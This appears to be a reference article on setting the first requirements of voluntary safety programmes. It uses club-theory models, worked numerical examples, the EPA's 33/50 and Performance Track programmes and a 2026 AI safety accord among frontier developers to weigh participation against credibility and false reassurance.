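# How high to set the first bar in voluntary safety programmes: participation, credibility and false reassurance

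## What a voluntary safety programme is and why its first requirements matter

In a voluntary safety programme, firms agree to safety requirements that no law obliges them to accept. Chemical makers, airlines, nuclear plant operators and clothing brands have joined such programmes, and since 2023 so have the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. The newest example is a White House accord on AI safety that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. The six companies met Trump administration officials on 3 December and, according to the White House statement that CNA (2026) reported, committed themselves to having "minimum internal standards" for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. It is now mostly up to the signatories to decide how demanding that minimum is. Under the September text, they meet among themselves to work out standards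 and best practices.

Most of the six are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. If the six set the minimum at what each already does, they can all comply in January without changing anything. This could happen. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. If they set the minimum much higher, one or more of them may miss the deadline or leave, and no law would stop them. Anyone who starts a voluntary programme faces this choice about the initial bar, which is what the programme requires of its first members.

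### Sponsors and what they can offer

Most of the research on voluntary programmes comes from environmental policy. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of that research, treats a programme as a kind of club. Members bear the cost of cleaner production and in return may use the programme's name, which gives customers, lenders and regulators information about conduct they cannot observe. Firms outside the programme cannot use the name, and one member's use of it does not limit another's. The same reasoning applies to safety, but carelessness can be harder to detect. Regulators can often measure a factory's emissions every year, whereas a firm that is careless about a rare catastrophe can look like a careful one for decades.

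The sponsor may be a government, a trade association or an independent body. Only a government agency can offer some rewards, such as fewer routine inspections. But favours to companies attract criticism, and Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, found that American agencies set tougher entry requirements for programmes with larger rewards, so the programmes with the largest rewards had the fewest members.

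A trade association has a different motive, since one firm's accident damages the reputation of the whole industry. It can also make the programme a condition of membership. This greatly increases uptake (the share of eligible firms that join and how it changes over time), but outsiders have some reason to suspect that an association will quietly weaken its rules once the programme is well regarded.

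Independent bodies range from campaign groups to technical organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose environmental management standard, ISO 14001, had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries by 2010. Sponsors sometimes compete. In forestry, for example, environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council, and industry groups responded with their own programmes, including the American Sustainable Forestry Initiative.

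### Practice, proof and consequence

A programme's bar has three parts: the practice members must follow, the proof they must give that they follow it, and the consequence if they do not. Potoski and Prakash similarly distinguish a programme's standards from its "swords", by which they mean outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. It seems worth separating proof from consequence within the swords too, because a programme can uncover a failure and then do nothing about it.

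The strongest proof that a firm complies is usually third-party verification, a check by a body that is neither the firm nor its trade association. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that such checks could become a trusted signal for AI systems, much as the financial audit became an expected sign of corporate credibility. The comparison is fair up to a point, but AI safety auditors have much less to work from than financial auditors, who apply accounting rules that somebody else wrote. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the White House document specifies neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

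Many programmes are strict on one part of the bar and lax on the others. The AI accord makes a real demand for proof by committing each company to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but the companies have not yet agreed on the practices the auditor will check. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the deadline is for hiring the auditor, not finishing an audit, and that a company that misses it faces no clear penalty.

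The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil has a certification standard for producers, but a company can be a member without being certified. The United Nations Global Compact, a corporate responsibility programme, relies far more on shared norms and the exchange of good practice than on monitoring. Under 33/50, a programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991 to cut toxic releases, the agency accepted a promise of any reduction, did not check whether individual firms kept it, and had no means of enforcing it.

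A programme that requires ambitious practices on paper may have a lower bar overall than one that requires modest ones and sends inspectors. Outsiders want to know how credible the programme is, meaning how far membership justifies concluding that a firm is safer. Credibility differs from trust, because people may trust a programme that has done nothing to deserve it.

### The case for starting low

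An incremental start means opening with a low bar and intending to raise it later. Its advocates begin from the fact that a sponsor has no hold over a firm that stays out. A firm that joins can change in several ways, first by learning. Potoski and Prakash describe a line of research in which firms fall short mainly because they lack the knowledge or the staff to do better, and for such firms a programme that spreads good practice may do more than one that punishes. This argument is strongest where nobody yet knows what good practice is, because a demanding bar set on the first day might oblige every member to adopt the wrong practices.

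Membership can also attract more members, because each additional firm makes the programme's name better known and so raises the value of belonging. Sharing a label gives members a reason to watch one another. Peer pressure here means pressure on a firm from other members whose own standing or business suffers if it fails. Those members may have the technical knowledge to see a problem before any regulator does. In the most favourable account, the sponsor raises the requirements step by step once most of the industry has joined, and firms that have spent money on compliance find it expensive to leave.

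That last step is the weakest part of the argument, because firms can anticipate it. Potoski and Prakash point out that companies may refuse to join if they fear that the sponsor will tighten the rules once leaving has become costly. Sponsors can ease this fear by limiting their own power to change the rules. ISO, for example, adopts or changes a standard only with the approval of two-thirds of the members that took part in drafting it and three-quarters of all voting members. But such limits also make it harder to raise the bar for good reasons. A sponsor that has won broad uptake will also not want to lose it, and so may set each revision close to what its members can already do.

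A programme that starts with a low bar therefore needs some pressure to raise it. Rival programmes and hostile campaigners can supply some of that pressure. In forestry, the industry's programme tightened its standards under attack from environmental groups, though the groups remained unsatisfied. Another source is a regulatory backstop, a law or regulator that can act if the voluntary programme fails. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Motivating without Mandates* that the most effective voluntary programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation, and that any effect researchers can detect on firms' behaviour is generally small. On that evidence, a low bar with no law behind it is unlikely to rise by itself.

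The first bar may also become law. Frontier AI developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks before any statute required them to. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then required companies to publish such frameworks and follow them. An advocate of starting low can reasonably count this as a success, since a voluntary practice became a legal duty. A critic can reply that legislators built on whatever the companies had chosen to write, so any weakness in the early frameworks carried over into the law.

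### The case for starting high

A demanding start means setting first requirements that many of the firms concerned do not yet meet. The argument for it is that if every firm in an industry can join without changing anything, outsiders cannot use membership to tell careful firms from careless ones.

The result may be worse than an uninformative label because of adverse selection, the tendency of a lenient programme to attract firms that want the label more than the improvement. A firm with a poor record gains a good deal from being listed with respected firms, while one with an excellent record gains little and may not join. If the bar is demanding, a firm with a poor record has to improve or remain visibly outside the programme, where a customer, an insurer or a regulator can ask why. On this view, the programme works partly by showing which firms refuse to join, and a sponsor who lowers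 the bar to bring them in loses that information.

Darnall and Sides pooled the results of nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes from 1999 to 2007, counting only measured changes in pollution or in related conditions such as recycling and time out of compliance. The results give good reason to doubt that joining a programme makes a firm cleaner. In EPOnline's *Study* (2008), Darnall attributes these disappointing results partly to participants who took credit without adhering to the goals, and partly to the goals, which could be weaker than those that non-participating firms had set for themselves. She says that specific and challenging goals lead to higher performance. However, this is a proposed explanation for the results, and comparing members with non-members cannot show how many members would have joined a programme with harder goals.

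The main problem with a demanding first standard is that very few firms may join. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Government Clubs* that government programmes can have high growth or high standards, but not both. Where firms compete hard, the few that join bear costs that their rivals avoid, and they may not bear them for long. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, cites Anthropic, which gave up a strict guarantee about new model releases and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Thomas infers that the industry should write binding rules under government oversight, which implies that a high bar is stable only when no firm can opt out.

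Some sponsors try to combine wide participation with demanding standards by offering grades of membership. The American green building programme LEED certifies buildings at four levels (Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum), so a firm can choose how much to take on. This helps firms more than outsiders, who have to know how far apart the levels are and may well remember only that the building has a certificate.

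Much of the disagreement between the two camps is factual, about whether the low bar will rise and what people will believe about the members in the meantime.

### False reassurance

False reassurance occurs when a programme leads people to believe that a risk is better controlled than it is. Several audiences can be misled, and they act on the false belief in different ways.

Customers may buy from a firm they would otherwise have avoided or inspected for themselves. Labels influence some buyers. In one experiment that Potoski and Prakash describe, women were more likely to buy clothes when told that the maker belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution, but men and shoppers in outlet stores were not.

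A voluntary programme may reassure the public enough that people stop pressing for anything better. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the companies' commitment to controls and audits "should give people more confidence" in the technology. He posted it in the same week as the signing, about four months before the minimum standards were due. The post was an attempt to reassure people, but it doesn't prove that anyone felt reassured.

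Regulators may inspect a voluntary programme's participants less often. According to research cited by Potoski and Prakash, after 33/50 began, inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participating firms and rose by 8% for the others, although the EPA had promised participants no special treatment. This shift was sensible if the participants were cleaner, but otherwise the programme had drawn scrutiny away from firms that needed it. Legislators can make a larger version of the same mistake by not passing a law because a voluntary programme appears to have dealt with the problem. Some scholars suspect that industries set up programmes to avoid such laws, in which case a weak programme can remove the regulatory backstop that might have made it stronger.

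A voluntary safety programme can also falsely reassure the firm itself, the audience people most easily forget. A board that receives a clean audit every year may stop asking whether the audit covers the hazard most likely to hurt somebody. This is harmful because the firm is best placed to prevent an accident.

False reassurance is a separate problem from ineffectiveness. A useless programme that nobody believes in wastes its members' time but reassures nobody, while a programme that does some good can still reassure falsely. Suppose that a plant has a 10% chance of a serious accident over its lifetime, that joining a programme cuts the chance to 8%, and that the neighbours come to believe it is 1%. If they then drop their demand for a safety law that would have cut the chance to 3%, they are worse off than if the programme had never existed. The harm depends on what people would have done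 without the false belief, so it is much harder to measure than a programme's effect on accidents.

### Five questions to put to any programme

Sponsors in pollution control, chemicals, nuclear power, aviation, garment making and offshore drilling had to choose a first bar long before AI companies did, and their records allow some comparison. The same five questions apply to each:

1. What was the first bar, in practice, proof and consequence?
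2. Who joined, who stayed out, and were the firms that joined already the safer ones?
3. Did the bar rise, and if so, was it the sponsor's plan, pressure from other members, a disaster or a law that raised it?
4. What happened to safety, compared with what would probably have happened anyway?
5. Who relied on the programme, and did they have good reason to?

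## A model of who joins and what joining proves

A firm considering a voluntary safety programme weighs the burdens of membership against its benefits. Potoski and Prakash compare such programmes to clubs, drawing on club theory, a branch of economics that goes back to a 1965 article by James Buchanan and covers goods such as golf courses and toll bridges. Fees tend to be small, so the main burden of sharing in a programme's reputation is doing what the programme requires, which can still be expensive. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, cite an estimate of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility for setting up the management system that ISO 14001 requires and paying an outside auditor to examine it.

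A sponsor has to police members as well as attract them. Once a firm can use the programme's name, it can save money by ignoring the rules (economists call this shirking), and if outsiders find out, every member's reputation suffers. But policing makes membership less attractive. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programmes, concludes that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk even where the standards are strict.

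Potoski and Prakash also point out that a programme that every firm joins does little to identify the leaders. This probably matters less for safety than for marketing. If every firm in an industry met a demanding standard, the label would no longer distinguish between them, but the public would have little reason to complain.

### The joining condition

Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2011), in a paper also called *Green Clubs*, turn the decision into algebra. Let θ be the programme's standard, α the cost to a firm of each unit of it, c(n) the fee each member pays in a club of n members, and p the extra price that customers pay for a certified product. A firm joins when

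p ≥ αθ + c(n).

Customers will pay at most f(θ), the value they get from buying the certified version. They do not pay for the cleaner air that everyone shares, because they enjoy it whether or not they buy. The fee, c(n), falls at first as more members share the fixed costs, then rises as the club becomes harder to run. If any firm may enter, firms keep joining until the net gain from joining is zero, when f(θ) − αθ − c(n) = 0.

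A stricter standard can therefore increase membership. At low standards, a small increase in θ raises what customers will pay by more than it raises firms' costs, so more firms join. Beyond some point, costs rise faster and membership shrinks. A sponsor that weakens an already lax programme to recruit more firms may thus lose members, if customers know the standard.

Van 't Veld and Kotchen then work out which standard each kind of sponsor would choose. A government that can tax or subsidise membership can reach the best combination of standard and size. Without those powers it can only set the standard, and because free entry uses up the private gains, it does best by maximising nθ, the number of members multiplied by the standard. An environmental group also wants to maximise nθ, so it chooses the same standard. An industry association cares about profit per member. If it has to admit everyone,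 entry eliminates that profit and the association has no reason to start a programme. If competition law lets it restrict entry, it keeps the club small and chooses a lower standard than the government would.

The government may still prefer the industry's programme when the public benefit is slight, because that programme preserves some private gain. The public benefit is large near a chemical plant or a reactor, where the neighbours bear much of the danger and may buy none of the product. There, in the model, the other sponsors' programmes are the better choice. However, the model omits a trade association's concern for the whole industry's reputation, which is a strong motive to recruit widely.

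Their treatment of cheating shows why a programme needs membership to be worth more than it costs. Suppose that the sponsor catches a cheat with probability q in each period and expels it for good. A firm will comply only if its surplus from honest membership, after all fees and monitoring costs, is at least

((1 − δ)(1 − q)/q) × αθ,

where δ is the value today of a dollar received next period. If δ is 0.9 and the sponsor catches half of all cheats, the surplus must be a tenth of the cost of compliance. If it catches one in ten, the surplus must be nine-tenths of that cost. Expulsion does not frighten a firm that was barely breaking even, and free entry pushes firms towards breaking even.

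The outcome depends on whether customers can see expulsions. If they cannot, firms keep joining to cheat. Customers foresee this and refuse to buy, so an open programme survives only if its monitoring is perfect. If customers can see expulsions, firms stop joining once one more member would make cheating worthwhile for everybody. A government or an industry sponsor may then deliberately choose imperfect monitoring to limit the programme's size indirectly. Sponsors therefore gain from publicising expulsions, though many would be tempted to handle them quietly.

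The customers in this model are never falsely reassured, because they know how closely the sponsor monitors and draw the correct conclusion. The firms are also all identical, so the model cannot show which kinds of firm a programme attracts.

### Ten firms and three possible bars

In the following example, which is this reference's own and uses invented numbers, safety costs some firms more than others. There are ten firms, numbered 1 to 10, and firm k pays k for each unit of safety. Firm 10 pays the most, perhaps because its plant is old. Membership brings every firm a benefit B of 10 wherever the bar θ is set, so firm k joins if its cost of meeting the bar, kθ, is at most 10.

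| Bar (θ) | Members | Total safety | Total cost to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 55 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 15 |

Total safety, again nθ, is the same for all three bars. The demanding bar achieves it for much less money because the two firms with the lowest safety costs provide all of it. But a sponsor who cares only about safety has no reason yet to prefer any of the three.

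The tie breaks if some firms were already safe before the programme. Suppose firms 1 to 5 each already provided one unit. The same firms join as before, but at bar 1 only the other five improve, which adds 5 units. At bar 2, five firms go from one unit to two, which also adds 5. At bar 5, two firms go from one unit to five, which adds 8. The demanding bar now adds the most safety, but a sponsor who reported only total safety among members would still see a tie.

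Danger may be greatest at the firms that a demanding bar keeps out. If a unit of safety at firms 6 to 10 prevents three times as much harm as it does elsewhere, the totals in the original example become 20, 10 and 10, and the lenient bar does best by a wide margin. With both complications included, bar 1 beats bar 5 whenever a unit of safety at firms 6 to 10 prevents more than 1.6 times as much harm as a unit at the others. The right bar therefore depends heavily on which firms are most dangerous, and a sponsor may know very little about that when the programme opens.

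The results also depend on what outsiders know about the bar. If they assume that every member meets bar 5, whatever the real requirement, then at bar 1 they overestimate ten firms by 4 units each, or 40 in total. The total error is 15 units at bar 2 and zero at bar 5. If outsiders could instead see the bar and rewarded members in proportion to it, so that B were 10θ, all ten firms would join at any of the three bars, and the strictest would be best. Rewards would not keep rising in proportion to the bar forever, but explaining clearly what a programme requires may increase participation more than lowering the bar.

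### What outsiders can infer

At bar 5, an outsider can conclude from a firm's membership that its cost of safety is no more than 2. At bar 1, the outsider can conclude nothing about a firm's cost from its membership, because every firm has joined. The inference at bar 5 also depends on verification, because without it all ten firms could claim to meet the bar at no cost. Gugerty (2009), in *Signaling Virtue*, similarly argues that charities' accountability programmes can signal quality if they set high standards and fees and check compliance rigorously.

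A credible programme may still fail to improve safety. If firms 1 and 2 had provided five units of safety all along, membership at bar 5 would be excellent evidence of their quality, but the programme would not have made anybody safer.

Adverse selection arises when firms know more about themselves than the label shows. Take four firms that deserve safety ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each can publish its own record and let customers judge it, or join a lenient programme whose members all receive credit for their average rating. If all four join, the average is 5, and the firms rated 6 and 8 would do better publishing their own records. When they leave, the average falls to 3, so the firm rated 4 leaves too, and only the firm rated 2 remains.

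This need not happen to every programme that admits poor performers. ISO 14001 is open to firms with bad compliance records, but Prakash and Potoski find in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that it appeals most to middling performers and less to leaders and laggards. They also estimate, in a 2005 analysis of about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, that certification improved compliance with government rules after allowing for each facility's previous record. Facilities chose whether to join, so some may have been improving anyway. Still, this is reasonable evidence that open entry alone does not ruin a programme. ISO 14001 requires a costly management system and strongly encourages outside audits, which probably deters firms that want only the certificate.

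### When membership attracts members

So far, each firm's benefit has not depended on how many others join. Peer pressure changes this. A firm that stays out of a programme with one member attracts little notice, but suppliers and competitors may ask the last firm outside why it hasn't joined. To represent this, let B = 4 + 16 × (share of firms that have joined). In each round, every firm compares its cost with B at the current membership. The table gives the number of members after each round.

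| Round | Open at bar 2 | Open at bar 1 | Raise bar from 1 to 2 | Raise bar from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Final total safety | 12 | 10 | 20 | 6 |

When the programme opens at bar 2, B is 4, which is enough for firms 1 and 2 to join. Their membership raises B to 7.2, so firm 3 joins, and this continues up to firm 6. B is then 13.6, but firm 7's cost is 14, so recruitment stops. When the programme opens at bar 1, the same initial B attracts four firms, which raises B to 10.4, enough for all ten to join. B is then 20, and the sponsor can raise the bar to 2 without losing anyone, since even firm 10's cost rises only to 20. Total safety is then 20, compared with 12 when the programme opens at bar 2.

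Encouraged by this, the sponsor raises the bar to 3. Firms 7 to 10 would now pay more than 20, so they leave, and B falls to 13.6. That is too little for firms 5 and 6, so they leave too, followed by firm 4 and then firm 3. Only firms 1 and 2 remain. If the sponsor lowers the bar to 2 again, membership grows from two to six and stops, as it did the first time. To regain the others, the sponsor has to return to bar 1 and start over.

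These results depend on several assumptions, so they support an incremental start less strongly than they appear to. The gain comes mostly from avoiding an opening bar that is slightly too high. Opening at 1.8 would have attracted all ten firms and produced total safety of 18 without staging. Membership is just as sensitive at the top of the range, where raising the bar to 2.2 instead of 3 would still have cut it to six.

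The firms are also short-sighted, in that each looks at the current benefit and ignores the 1.6 that its own entry would add. If firms took this into account, all ten would join at bar 2 from the beginning, and starting low would gain very little. Starting low would matter more in an industry where peer pressure is negligible until most firms have joined.

The example assumes that firms lose nothing by leaving. If a departing firm suffered embarrassment or wasted investment worth 10, all ten would stay at bar 3 and total safety would reach 30. But firms 7 to 10 would be members at a loss, and they might never have joined if they had foreseen this.

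The most doubtful assumption is that membership is worth as much to a firm at bar 1 as at bar 2. Suppose customers and peers see how easy bar 1 is and give only half the benefit for meeting it. The programme then stops at six members and stays there when the bar rises to 2 and the full benefit returns. Total safety is 12, the same as with the demanding start. In this example, the incremental start works only because people give an easy programme more credit than it deserves, and that mistake also produces false reassurance.

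### Joining to forestall regulation

The benefit B may also come from avoiding a law, not just from customers and peers. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a game in three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then sees these cuts and decides whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying for stricter rules. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

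If, for example, a law would be worth 10 to the public and lobbying for it would cost them 4 in time and money, firms can dissuade them from lobbying by offering voluntary measures worth about 6. If lobbying cost 8, measures worth about 2 would be enough, and if it cost more than 10, firms would not need to offer anything. Firms therefore do more voluntarily as lobbying gets cheaper, but only up to a point. When lobbying is very cheap, firms may find it too expensive to forestall the law and stop trying. Firms also free-ride on each other's efforts, so they can forestall a law in more circumstances if they coordinate, which a voluntary programme helps them do.

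Maxwell and colleagues conclude that the public gains when firms cut pollution voluntarily to forestall a law. If people lobbied after those cuts, they would start from a lower level of pollution and end with stricter control overall. To keep them from lobbying, firms must therefore offer an outcome at least as good as that, which is better than the public could have won without the voluntary cuts. The proof requires that neither side's lobbying greatly changes how effective the other side's is. The gain is measured against what lobbying would have produced, which in their model is usually weaker than the ideal rule.

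I would put more weight on another condition, that voluntary cuts are binding and visible to the public. Cuts in pollution from a pipe may come close to meeting it, but precautions against a rare explosion do not. In the rough illustration, if people believe the voluntary measures are worth 6 when they are worth 2, they stay at home and lose 4.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of regulation matters. Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states from 1987 to 1992. They found lower releases per dollar of goods shipped in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and they treated membership as a measure of the threat. To keep pollution's own effect on membership from distorting the result, they predicted membership partly from education and voting. But educated or left-leaning states might have cleaner industry for other reasons, so the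 result is suggestive at best.

A regulator may also offer the voluntary agreement itself. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argue that agreements in which a government gives firms publicity and modest technical help may be weak tools, used when political opposition has ruled out a tax. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* concludes that a firm's action to pre-empt policy improves welfare if the regulator can only impose a mandatory rule, but reduces it if the regulator chooses a voluntary agreement.

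In Lyon and Maxwell (2016), *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, a firm that shows it can do more may face stricter demands from regulators than other firms do if legislation passes anyway. This gives the most capable firms a reason not to show their ability, which could contribute to adverse selection.

### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

Competition makes all this harder when the first firm to finish takes most of the reward. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model two developers racing for a large prize. In each round a developer either takes precautions, which take money and time, or skips them and moves faster. A winner that has skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. The researchers mostly assume that skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half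 times as fast. At that speed, the racers would collectively do better with precautions whenever the chance of disaster exceeds about 33%, but left to themselves they tend to skip precautions until the chance reaches about 78%. A programme could help when the chance is between these figures.

Before racing, the developers may promise each other to be careful, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. If one breaks the promise, the other or an outside institution slows that developer down as a sanction. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no sanction. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that copy whichever strategies earn most, and compare the results with those of a system that punishes all risk-taking.

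In the lower part of the troublesome range, the most common strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish those who break it. Developers using this strategy also skip precautions when a rival refuses to promise, so the rival gains no advantage over them by refusing. Where the risk is low, developers that openly refuse to promise are the most common, which is desirable in the model because caution would waste time. Punishing all risk-taking could suppress them. But when punishing others also does serious harm to the punisher, some developers make the promise and break it. More would presumably do so if breaking it had no consequences.

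The result supports voluntary commitments with real sanctions, but gives little support to those without them. Even so, it is not a direct guide to policy. The race has only two developers, and Han and colleagues leave commitments among larger groups to future work, though they expect similar conclusions. In the standard setting, the prize is 10,000, compared with a running benefit of 4 per round, and the sanction cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half a careful rival's speed of 1. It is unclear how one AI company could slow another that much. Cheating is also always detected in the model, whereas a real company may be able to hide a skipped safety test for a long time.

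The model's most serious limitation is that a disaster destroys the reckless developer's own winnings and harms nobody else. This is why a one-in-four chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the calculation included the public's losses, caution would be worthwhile at much lower risks, including many at which these developers would openly refuse to promise anything.

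## Two American pollution programmes with opposite first bars

In the 1980s the EPA ranked industrial plants by the risk that their air emissions posed to public health. A few companies were unusually dangerous, but they were generally obeying the law, so the agency could not make them do more. William Reilly, then its head, persuaded the nine companies at the top of the 1989 list to promise to cut their toxic air emissions by 83% by 1993. In his next programme, 33/50, the agency asked much less of many more firms. Coglianese and Nash compare 33/50 with Performance Track, a programme the EPA opened in 2000 that was far harder to join.

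### A short letter and a certificate

The 33/50 programme took its name from its goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. These national goals bound no individual firm. A firm could join by promising to cut only one of the chemicals, and the EPA supplied a one-paragraph sample letter for the purpose. Every firm received the same certificate of appreciation in return. According to an evaluation that the EPA commissioned in 1995, up to 40% of companies received certificates although the agency could not quantify the cuts they had promised. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) gives a more favourable account, in which firms had to file a plan and more than 82% named specific targets.

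About 1,300 of the roughly 8,000 companies that the EPA invited joined (Innes and Sam count over 10,000 invitations). The agency wrote to the largest emitters first, and 64% of them accepted, compared with about 13% of the smaller firms it approached later. Members accounted for 59% of all releases of the 17 chemicals in 1990. Advocates of a lenient start hope for this result, since sponsors most want to reach the firms with the most pollution to cut. However, the EPA never raised the entry requirement. It eventually helped to create a more selective award for strong performers, but a firm could still join the programme with a vague letter.

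### How much of the reduction was due to 33/50

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 55%, or 824 million pounds, between 1988 and 1995, so the country met both goals. But about 28% of that reduction came before the programme began. The EPA had some reason to measure from 1988. It was the latest year with complete data, and firms that had cut releases early objected that a later baseline would favour those that had waited. According to EPA staff, industry also liked an early baseline because it made success more certain.

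One solvent, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, accounted for about a fifth of the reduction up to 1996, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required its phase-out anyway. The EPA also proposed or issued rules aimed at almost all of the 17 chemicals between 1988 and 1991. Some of the reported fall may not have been real, because a firm that uses less than a certain amount of a chemical no longer has to report releasing it. Research that Coglianese and Nash cite suggests this could explain as much as 40% of reported reductions. The three figures add up to 88% of the programme's apparent success, but they overlap, so the real deduction is smaller.

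Comparing members with other firms avoids some of these problems, because the treaty and the reporting rules applied to both. From 1991 to 1994, members cut their releases of the targeted chemicals by 49% and non-members by 30%. The gap of 19 percentage points probably overstates the programme's effect, because firms that were already planning cuts had good reason to join.

Economists have tried to correct for this, and they disagree about what effect remains. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and allowed for differences between firms that did and did not join. They found that the programme was associated with a decline of about 28% in the targeted chemicals from 1991 to 1993. Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and also found evidence that the programme reduced pollution.

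Coglianese and Nash report the 2006 results of Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, who left out two chemicals that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out. She found that releases did not fall in most industries and rose in the chemical industry. They fell in paper and fabricated metals, but the metals firms achieved this by sending waste to recyclers, whereas the EPA had wanted them to produce less waste.

Part of the disagreement is about which chemicals to count. Including the banned ones may add the treaty's effect to the programme's, so Gamper-Rabindran was probably right to exclude them. Another part is about timing, because releases were falling across industry in these years. Innes and Sam cite a 2007 paper in which the effect Khanna and Damon found disappears after allowing for this general trend. Innes and Sam say they also allowed for the trend, using a wider range of manufacturers, and they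 still found an effect.

Researchers also disagree about what counted as taking part. The EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its plants participated. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, therefore studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 member companies. They found no detectable difference in releases between plants that had made their own commitments to the EPA and plants that had not. This is good evidence that a plant's own pledge had little effect on its releases. It is weaker evidence against the whole programme, because a head office that had joined may have ordered cuts at every plant, including those that had made no pledge.

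33/50 may have reduced pollution in some industries, but even that is far from certain. The uncertainty matters because members were inspected less often after 33/50 began. If Gamper-Rabindran is right, many of these firms had not become any cleaner. Innes and Sam also found that the prospect of fewer inspections had encouraged firms to join.

The public was probably less misled than the inspectors. Innes and Sam found little sign that membership brought broad public recognition, and even a researcher had to make some effort to get the members' names. National environmental groups had asked the EPA to require documented reductions in the use of toxic chemicals, and they tended to see the programme as "a public relations ploy".

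### Performance Track

A facility could join Performance Track only if it had an environmental management system that an independent assessor had examined, a sustained record of obeying environmental law, and some past environmental improvements. It also had to promise progress in four areas over the next three years and keep in touch with its local community. Applicants had to fill in a 29-page form and provide three community references. EPA staff then checked the facility's compliance record. Members had to write an 11-page progress report every year, which the agency put on its website, and reapply after three years. Staff visited about a tenth of members annually and removed some that fell short.

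In return, members could use the programme's logo, meet senior officials and expect fewer routine inspections. Those that produced large quantities of hazardous waste could store it for 180 days without a permit, twice the usual limit. The EPA estimated that members would together save about $700,000 over three years through less paperwork and greater flexibility, a small sum when divided among several hundred facilities. Some environmental managers told Coglianese and Nash that keeping waste for longer was undesirable because it increased the risk of a spill.

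Performance Track's first round of applications brought in 227 facilities, partly because the EPA had approached members of 33/50 and its other programmes. By April 2008 it had 533. Comparing these figures with 33/50's understates the difference, because 33/50 counted companies, and Performance Track had partnerships with some 200 companies when it closed. The cost of a management system can't fully explain the difference, since nearly 5,600 American facilities already had the ISO 14001 certificate that satisfied this requirement. EPA staff routinely contacted the managers of these facilities, but most of the facilities did not join.

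Those that did join were often not the facilities with the most to clean up. About half held no major environmental permit, and only a quarter were major sources of air pollution. Members chose their own areas for improvement, and about two-thirds of their commitments were in areas such as energy, water and waste, where cutting back can save a facility money. The EPA reported large reductions in all three, but had no estimate of how much members would have cut without the programme.

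The programme's demanding application also did not always select good performers. In 2007 the EPA's independent inspector general found that some members had worse compliance records or toxic releases than their sector's average. The office that ran Performance Track disputed the criticisms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *EPA will cancel Performance Track* (2009) summarises a December 2008 newspaper investigation that accused the programme of praising companies with suspect environmental records and spending millions on recruitment and publicity. The investigation also found that the EPA had not independently confirmed that members kept their pledges. Visits to a tenth of members a year could easily have left many pledges unchecked.

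Performance Track therefore required a lot of paperwork but had a rather lower standard of proof. A firm with a poor environmental record and a well-staffed environmental department might have found it easier to join than a clean firm without the staff to complete the forms.

### Why the EPA closed it

Lisa Jackson, head of the EPA under President Obama, halted the programme in March 2009, two months after her confirmation. In a memorandum to members (EPA, 2009), she wrote that the programme dated from a different era and that members of Congress and others had asked the agency to reconsider it. She praised the programme's members and named no specific failure. She had been blunter in December 2008, before taking office, when she called it "one of those window-dressing programs that has little value", as quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *EPA Performance Track Program* (2009). The EPA's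 *Notice To Terminate the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009) made the closure final on 14 May and ended members' low priority for inspection.

The timing suggests that the new administration closed Performance Track because the programme had lost credibility with the press, some in Congress and Jackson. The closure does not show that members had failed to cut pollution. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, was still evaluating the programme when Jackson halted it, and the EPA told members that the evaluation would continue.

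### Why larger rewards came with harder entry

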